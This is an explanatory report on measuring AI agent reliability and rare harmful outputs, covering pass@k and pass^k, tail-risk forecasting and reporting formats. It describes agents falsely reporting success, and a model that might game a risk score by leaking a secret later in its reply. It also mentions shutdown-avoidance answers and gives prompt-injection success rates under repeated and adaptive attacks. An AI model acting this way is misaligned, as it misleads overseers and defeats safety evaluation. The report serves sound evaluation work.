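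A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs did better, at about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a team reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half the runs it flagged would be fine, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Checking the database directly is still the obvious choice where possible, because a transcript can't settle whether the refund exists.

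### How long failures stay hidden in a live system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant without such checks, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to one user. Over eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 software tests. Wu included only failures that the tests had missed, so the figures don't show how well tests work in general.

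In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to the user as a normal news digest.

Error messages also lost information about what had caused the failure. One job failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response had included that explanation, but three layers of software each passed on a shorter version of the error until the explanation was gone. An engineer who saw only the final message might reasonably assume the fault was temporary and keep retrying.

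In another case, Wu added a small program to repeat failed steps, but the way it returned errors silently stopped about twenty scripts that used it. Retry code needs its own tests, including one in which every retry fails.

### Repairing a run or sampling again

If a check does find a problem, the software can run the same step again or tell the agent what went wrong. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared the two on 55 wrong runs, using simple programs that recalculated totals and looked for missing tool calls. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue under different conditions:

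| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (plain resampling) | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The finding in detail, with the values | 36% |

Resampling alone fixed 16% of the failed runs, so only improvement beyond that is evidence that the repair worked. Naming the failed check was the only method that still had a clear advantage after correcting for the number of methods tested. Giving agents the detailed finding did no better, even though it often contained the correct total, so the agents weren't simply copying an answer. Across all 120 runs, including those that needed no repair, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

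*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 536 failures by teams of agents doing web tasks. One targeted intervention repaired 20.15% of them, while up to three complete reruns repaired at most 6.90%, even with feedback on the failed answer. However, the study used a temperature of 0, which reduces the variety that makes resampling useful.

Feedback about an error doesn't always recover more failures than resampling does. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs to control robots. On average, feedback raised the recovery rate by 18.1 points over resampling, but feedback from a different episode did almost as well, so the details of the specific error may have added little. When the robot had to insert a nut, resampling recovered 97.5% of failures and feedback only 82.5%. Tests of a repair method should therefore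 include plain resampling as a control. Neither approach helps if the tool itself is broken. In Dubey's tests, retrying such calls returned the same bad result.

A repaired run still counts as a failed first attempt. The pass@k formula doesn't apply because the repair builds on the failed attempt. Evaluators can report the success rate before repair, the rate after repair, and the rate after the same number of plain resamples.

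### What an agent's log needs

The log described earlier has one entry for each attempt. An agent's log needs further entries beneath it, one for each tool call, with roughly these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Call ID | One identifier per call, plus the ID of any call it repeats |
| Action key | One identifier per intended action, shared by all its repeats |
| Request | Tool, exact arguments and time, written before the request goes out |
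| Starter | Agent or surrounding software, and whether the model saw the previous error |
| Response | The full result or original error, and whether the data is complete |
| Fault | Passing, lasting or unknown |
| Effect | None, once, more than once or unknown, with the evidence |
| Repair | Any feedback the agent received, and the step where the run resumed |

The entry for the whole run should also record what the agent claimed at the end, the last measurement it saw before making the claim, and a grade based on the real state of the files or accounts.

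The response field has to show whether a result was empty or blocked. During Wu's 60-day incident, the operating system was refusing access to the diagnostic tools, but the log recorded their blank output as normal. Saving every model and tool response also lets engineers replay a run up to a chosen step. Luan and colleagues found that these replays reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete reruns.

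The fault and effect fields often have to stay "unknown" until later. In the $400 example, a log that closed when the agent finished would record only one charge. The software should check the billing records again after the longest delay the service allows, or at the end of the day if the service states no limit. The log would then show two charges under the action key shared by calls 3 and 5, and the evaluator could change the run's grade from correct to wrong.

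## Estimating rare harmful outputs when people keep trying

Retries help a user who wants working code, because only one answer has to be correct. They also increase the risk from dangerous outputs, because one harmful answer is enough and every further attempt is another chance to get it. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of producing a harmful output, the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-q)^k$. If a model answers safely in 99.9% of attempts, about one in ten people who try 100 times will get a harmful answer.

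The formula doesn't cover someone who changes approach after each refusal. For that case, evaluators have to run whole sequences of attempts and count those that end in a harmful output.

### What an average risk leaves out

Suppose a model produces a harmful output in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average. The risk could be the same for every prompt, or it could all come from 1% of prompts that carry a 1% risk each:

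| Chance of at least one harmful output | All prompts alike | Risk in 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a random prompt | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 attempts, each at a new random prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 attempts at one random prompt | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 100 attempts at one of the risky prompts | – | 63% |

When the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, a smaller share of users ever see harmful outputs, because the same few people see them repeatedly. But a user who has one of those prompts and keeps trying will probably get a harmful output.

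A test that runs each prompt once can't distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 random prompts, it would find no harmful output about 90% of the time in either case. Finding none is also weak evidence of safety. If $n$ independent runs produce no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the average risk is about $3/n$, so showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no harmful output. Measuring a risk of that size to within 20% takes about a million runs.

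In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful behavior an evaluation can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from a standard benchmark. For each request, they sampled one answer from each model at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1, and used a judge model to label the harmful ones.

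| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is probably too high, because the judge's errors accumulate too. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe. A team that samples this heavily should have people check the flagged answers.

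### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A company can't test every query that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict the riskiest of many queries from a much smaller test. It works as follows:

1. Collect $m$ test queries from the same source as the ones the model will face in use.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that an output shows the unwanted behaviour.
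3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About $i$ in every $m+1$ queries score at least as high as the $i$-th highest.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S=a\psi+b$, where $S$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
6. Extend the line to $S=1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, then convert the score back to a probability:

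$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}\qquad\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, a plot of the logarithm of $S$ against the score is nearly straight at high scores.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries. For simplicity, the line goes through only two of the ten points:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
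|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test (tenth-highest of 1,000) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test (highest of 1,000) |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities are $10^{-6}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-1.5}$ and $10^{-0.75}$. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. The test contained no query with a risk above 0.1%, but the forecast for 10,000 queries includes one with a risk of 3.2%. A person who sent that query 20 times would have a 47% chance of getting the harmful output at least once.

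Jones and colleagues use the same line for two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

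### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

Across all settings, 72% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true highest risk. The share was 86% with 900 test queries and a target of 90,000. Their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

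The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But some of the true risks were as low as $10^{-40}$, and mistaking that for $10^{-36}$ makes no practical difference. Measured as differences in probability, the average errors were all below 0.02.

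These forecasts used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. Real answers can give the same information in many wordings, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. The average error in the forecast probabilities was 0.17. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

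The method also worked for harmful choices by models that nobody was trying to misuse. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as avoiding a shutdown, and varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most needed for questions where the test found no instructions that made the misaligned answer the more likely one. For those questions, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

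### Why a forecast can be too high or too low

Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction will be wrong if the pattern changes below the deepest measurement.

According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake. But it can underestimate risk if the test queries don't include a rare, high-risk kind of query that appears in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the error into three parts.

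One part comes from the method's assumption that the highest score is ten times as rare as the tenth-highest. The true ratio varies by chance, but its geometric mean is about 17. Scores therefore rise more slowly with rarity than the fitted line does, and the forecast tends to be too high. This bias doesn't depend on the model, and a better formula for estimating rarity can remove it, though the random error remains.

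A second part of the error comes from fitting a straight line when the true relationship is curved. The forecast is then too high if the scores level off among rarer queries and too low if they rise faster than the line.

The third part, the missing kind of query, is the most worrying. If 1% of prompts carry all the risk, as in the example above, a test of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the risky ones. Every score would then come from a harmless prompt, and a line fitted to those scores could not reveal the risky prompts. Once the model was in use, about 100 of its first 10,000 prompts would be risky.

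Schwarzer and Niekum found that this kind of optimism is common with real prompts. Using toxic prompts from WildChat, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts had been too low only a third of the time, probably because all their queries about a substance came from the same model and the same instructions, so few rare kinds of query could be missing from the test sample. Real users send a much wider mix. A company that uses the method should therefore draw its test queries from real traffic and treat the forecast as a rough guide, not an upper limit.

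Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model to make its risks easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large group that stood in for real use, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. But a version of the training without safeguards made the forecast more accurate by making the model worse, raising the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by letting each score move the training only toward lower risk.

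A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, improved forecasts for toxic WildChat prompts in 33 of 40 sets not used in training. The researchers warn that a model could lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They therefore sampled longer replies and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 in 8,064 replies before it.

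### Measuring one query's risk with fewer runs

All these forecasts depend on each query's elicitation probability, which takes many samples to estimate when it is small. Two newer methods need fewer samples because they use a less safe version of the same model that often gives harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw $N$ answers from the less safe model and give each harmful one a weight, which is its probability under the original model, $P$, divided by its probability under the less safe one, $U$:

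$$\hat q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{harmful }x}\frac{P(x)}{U(x)}$$

Suppose the less safe model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. Each gets a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is $100/2{,}000/500$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

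In practice the weights differ from answer to answer. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the less safe one rarely gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for the less safe version that best matched the original's harmful answers, and used it for all the requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

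That comparison works only for risks large enough to measure directly. Even with 10,000 direct samples, if ten answers are harmful, the risk could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Importance sampling also gave much smaller estimates, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to check by direct sampling.

The same study shows that the risk measured for one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk when a user rewords it. The researchers had a model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A test that only regenerated responses to the original wording would have rated the request as practically safe.

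They then used risk estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate between two models. At each token, they mix the scores from the original model with those from a version that rarely refuses:

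$$z_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha\,z_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{less safe}}$$

The mixture is the less safe model at $\alpha=0$ and the original model at $\alpha=1$. The researchers measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is still common. They found that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases, so they extend the line to $\alpha=1$. If the mixture complies 32% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$, 10% at 0.6, 3.2% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.8, the line gives 0.1% for the original model.

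Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested how well their method and direct sampling could pick out those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, which is useful for deciding what to investigate, but not that its estimated rates are equally precise.

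Their method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used one fixed, less safe model, whereas Angell and colleagues had searched for a good one. It is too early to say which method is better.

| | Forecast from the highest scores | Importance sampling | Mixing two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Highest risk among many queries | Risk of one query | Risk of one query |
| Main assumption | A straight line at the high end, and no missing kinds of query | The less safe model produces the same kinds of harmful answer | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line |
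| Reported saving | Up to 100 times fewer queries in the 900-query test | 10–20 times fewer samples | Up to 30 times fewer runs |
| Tested on | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Five open models | One open model |

The forecast complements the other two methods. A team could estimate each query's risk with importance sampling, then forecast the highest risk among many more queries. Both newer methods require access to the model's internal scores, so outside evaluators can't use them on most commercial models. Their published tests cover only single replies. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to longer conversations and whole test procedures, where the same calculation would work with any pass-or-fail result.

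### What the system cards report

When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card, which is a report on the model's safety tests. Some system cards now show how results change with the number of tries. They do this mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 known attacks. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

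| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If every attempt on Claude Fable 5 had the same 0.6% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.6% of the time. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the risk comes mostly from some scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the overall rate after 15 attempts was 1.0%, but it ranged from 0.0% for ordinary tool use to 4.1% for agents that control a computer's graphical interface.

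Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In 23% of those runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that adapt to the model, and gives both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts | Successful attempts | Successful attempts, extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, extra safeguards |
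|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 on each of 40 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 on each of 14 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 on each of 110 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the extra safeguards stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they protected only two more of the 40 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed. In the browser tests, by contrast, the 29 successful attempts were concentrated in just 10 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 26.

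Nearly all the successful coding attacks were on responses from the older model. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the earlier attacker's test led to a successful attack. By the $3/n$ rule, its rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 0.8%. The requests it answered may also have been easier to handle because the filter had removed the others.

The attackers had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the system they face and risk detection with every attempt. The result also depends heavily on the attacker. In the two coding rows, one attacker succeeded six times as often as the other against the same model in the same scenarios.

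Older figures show a similar gap between one try and many. VentureBeat (2026) reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If the test had 14 scenarios, like the newer one, each scenario would account for about 7 percentage points.

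Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable figures by number of attempts for its newest models. The Gray Swan results in Anthropic's card include Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the best result of any non-Anthropic model, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters and the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

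OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates the model in conversations where an attacker tries to get harmful help. The model passes only if it stays safe in all $n$ attempts, which is the same measure as pass^k. OpenAI plots the pass rate against $n$ and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

OpenAI reports its prompt injection results as an average per query. The share of queries where the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. This average doesn't show how likely repeated attacks are to succeed. If every scenario carried the same risk, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in 19% of scenarios. If the model always failed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, that share would stay at 0.21%.

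## Choosing and reporting the metrics

The choice between an average and the chance of one success in many attempts also matters for ordinary work. Which failure rate to report depends on how many attempts people get, how well anyone checks the results, and how much harm a mistake does.

### Tasks, attempts or consistency

The best argument for per-task rates is that users do retry. A programmer who gets working code on the second try, half a minute later, has what they wanted. Per-task rates also allow a fair comparison between products that use retries differently. If one product runs a cheap model five times and another runs an expensive model once, a buyer wants to know which solves more tasks for the money, and the cheap model's first-attempt failure rate doesn't show that.

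Per-attempt rates matter because retries take time and aren't always possible. If users of the example product accept 20% of wrong answers, they make 281 retries per 1,000 tasks and gain 56 correct results, or one for every five retries. If each answer takes two minutes to produce and check, each extra correct result takes about ten minutes, compared with less than three minutes per correct result on first attempts. A failed attempt can also do harm that a later success doesn't undo, such as charging a customer twice. And an agent can't retry an email that it sent without anyone reading it first.

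Consistency matters most when the same job runs repeatedly and nobody checks the results. If a nightly report is right 95% of the time, the chance that it is right for 30 nights in a row is only 21%. At 99%, the chance is 74%.

When many customers each make one request, the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate, but consistency still affects how a company can handle those failures. Suppose one product always fails on the same 22% of requests, and another has a 22% chance of failing on any request. The company with the first product can learn which requests fail and send them to its staff. The company with the second has to check everything or accept the failures, because it can't learn which requests will fail. With a good checker and time to retry, the second product is better, because retries fix its failures but not the first product's.

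### Matching the metric to the use

The table gives recommended metrics for five uses, with the example product's results where they apply:

| Use | Main figure | Report with it | Example product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | pass@k, where k is the number of suggestions a user will read | Time or cost per useful suggestion | pass@3 of 85.4% |
| Code with strong tests | Per-task failure rate | Hidden failures found by a stricter check | 14.6% if the tests miss nothing, 16.4% if they miss a fifth of errors |
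| Customer service without review | First-attempt failure rate | pass^k and the kinds of request that fail | 22%, with a pass^3 of 68.6% |
| Irreversible actions | Share of runs with a wrong or duplicate effect, and its upper limit | The harm each kind of error does | Up to 22% |
| Misuse | Chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts, by scenario | The attacker's method and the safeguards in use | – |

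A team also needs to decide what success rate is good enough. Suppose nobody checks the results, and a failure does $c$ times as much harm as a success does good. Using the product is then worthwhile only if its success rate is above

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is 50% if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, 90% if it does nine times as much harm, and 98% if it does 49 times as much. The example product's 78% is enough only if $c$ is below about 3.5.

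Researchers have suggested thresholds in the same range. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues argue in their Princeton University *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that acts alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect, in a note from January 2026.

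One threshold isn't enough when failures differ greatly in severity. The Princeton researchers point out that a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database lower ordinary accuracy by the same amount. For irreversible actions, a team should set a separate limit for each level of harm.

### What evaluators publish now

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is one of the most detailed attempts to measure more than average accuracy. It evaluates 15 agents on both τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k, and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that often require web browsing. Its twelve metrics cover consistency, predictability (whether an agent can predict when it will fail), robustness to faults and rewording, and safety.

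Every model tested showed a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest models in the tracker, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, continue this pattern, but several more capable models have come out since.

The tracker's measure of outcome consistency for a task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

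where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An earlier formula contained an error that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so readers shouldn't compare scores from before and after the correction.

This score is easy to misread because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which succeeds 80.0% of the time. Agents with accuracies between 27% and 67% score only 0.55 to 0.73. A model can therefore become less consistent by this measure as its accuracy rises from low to moderate. This probably partly explains the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, since the overall reliability score includes consistency. pass^k avoids this problem because it increases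 only when more runs succeed.

The score also depends on the number of runs. The example product would score about 0.82 on average with five runs per task, the number the Princeton researchers use, and 0.78 with unlimited runs. Comparisons should use the same number of runs for every agent.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But even if a model had a 20-hour horizon, a company couldn't safely hand it every 20-hour job, because by definition it would fail about half of them.

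METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% falls between a model having an even chance on every task and always solving half of them. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so this implies a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, those figures would have been about 2% and 98%.

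METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they aren't a fully separate measurement. It fits one curve with two parameters to all the results, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which the January note estimates would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. This agrees with the $3/n$ rule, which puts the failure rate below 1% after 300 tasks without a failure. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

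Unrecorded failures also affect the human completion times behind this measure. METR estimates how long a task takes people mainly from their successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes failed human attempts into account, which raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

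An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A team that mostly writes inference code should expect a success rate well below 46%.

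Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI give some safety results by number of attempts. Scores on ordinary tasks need both the number of attempts and the selection rule, because a "three-attempt score" for the example product could be any of these:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct | 85.4% |
| The majority is correct | 80.0% |
| Average of the three attempts | 78.0% |
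| All three are correct | 68.6% |

Some test software makes it easy to report several measures together. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* describes a tool that gives the success rate per trial, pass@k and pass^k. In its example, four of five trials succeed, and the tool gives a pass^5 of 33% (0.8⁵). The unbiased estimate from those five trials is 0%, because one failed. Teams should check which formula their tool uses.

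### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. It notes that running more trials per test item reduces uncertainty but costs more, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages. In their comment on the draft, the Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and that reports should show how much results vary between runs of the same task.

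NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a second publication, shows why that variation is useful. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about whether arguments are logically valid. The average alone would have hidden that their answers to any given question were more consistent in the table set, and that differences between questions were smaller in the logic set. NIST also asks evaluators to state whether a score describes only the questions in the test or similar questions in general.

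*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific advice. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to run several trials per item, record how many they ran, and state how they combined the results, for example by pass@k, majority vote or average. They should also report uncertainty and keep full logs. It recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. For advice on getting a model's best performance, it refers readers to UK AISI's published protocol.

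These recommendations cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a benchmark score. But the guide leaves agent tests, misuse tests and the interpretation of results to other documents. It also doesn't recommend counting visible and hidden failures separately, so a company could follow it closely and still not know how many of its users accept wrong answers.

NIST is also working on guidance closer to real use. A draft it released in August helps organisations design tests around their own needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's AI 800-4 describes current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release.

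### A one-page report

The following format is a recommendation, not an existing standard. It shows the example product with up to three attempts and users who accept 20% of wrong answers. The margins are 95% intervals, calculated on the assumption that experts graded every output.

| Item | Example product |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Same model, settings and tools as users get |
| Tasks | 1,000 random user requests (800 easy, 200 hard) |
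| Attempts allowed | Three, with the prompt unchanged |
| Selection rule | User keeps the first answer that looks right |
| Attempts lost or rerun | None |
| **First attempts** | |
| Correct | 78.0% (±2.6) |
| Visible failures | 17.6% (±2.4) |
| Hidden failures | 4.4% (±1.3) |
| **After all attempts** | |
| Average attempts per task | 1.28 (±0.04) |
| Correct | 83.6% (±2.3) |
| Wrong but accepted | 8.9% (±1.8) |
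| Unresolved | 7.5% (±1.6) |
| **Further checks** | |
| Wrong share of answers accepted after a retry | 44% (±10) |
| pass^3, from separate repeated runs | 68.6% (±2.9) |

The company could truthfully advertise that users accept an answer in 92.5% of tasks. The report shows that the accepted answer is wrong in 8.9% of tasks, twice as many as on first attempts. It also gives the figure for buyers who can't use retries, which is 78%.

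If a company can sort its tasks by difficulty or type, it should add the final results for each group:

| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 99.0% | 1.0% | Below 0.1% |
| Hard tasks | 22.4% | 40.3% | 37.3% |

On hard tasks, users are almost twice as likely to end up with a wrong answer they believe as with a correct one. A company with these results might do better to warn users about such tasks than to offer a third attempt.

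Reports on products that act in the outside world need another row for wrong and duplicate effects, including those from runs that ended successfully. It also helps to describe the worst errors briefly, because percentages don't show their consequences.

### How the denominator changes the headline

An analyst can get very different failure rates from the same log, depending on the denominator. In the example product's three rounds, users reject 356 of 1,281 attempts, so the visible failure rate is 27.8% across all attempts, compared with 17.6% for first attempts alone. The overall rate is higher because users retry hard tasks more often, which raises those tasks' share from 20% of first attempts to 35% of all attempts.

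A rate based on all attempts also changes when the company changes its retry limit:

| Retries allowed | Visible failures per logged attempt | Unresolved tasks | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 17.6% | 78.0% |
| One | 23.9% | 10.5% | 82.5% |
| Two | 27.8% | 7.5% | 83.6% |

The model is the same in every row. A manager who watched only the first column would think it was getting worse, and one who watched only unresolved tasks would think it was improving quickly.

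Dividing failures by messages can make an unreliable product look good. Suppose the model sent 5,000 messages during those 1,000 tasks, many of them greetings, clarifying questions or replies to thanks. The 356 visible failures would then be 7.1% of messages. The company could lower the rate further by making the model ask more clarifying questions, even if they didn't help.

A per-user rate depends on how many tasks each user has and how the hard ones are distributed. Suppose 100 users bring ten tasks each, and 7.5% of all the tasks go unresolved. If every user has a random mix, about 54% of them will have at least one unresolved task. If 20 users bring all the hard tasks, only about 20% will, but those users will have nearly all the unresolved tasks and may well leave.

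Daily error figures mostly reflect how busy a product is. If one task in 1,000 ends in a serious error, a product with 1,000 tasks a day will have at least one serious error on 63% of days, while a product with ten tasks a day will have one on 1% of days. An operations team needs to know how many errors to expect each day, but comparisons between products should use errors per task.

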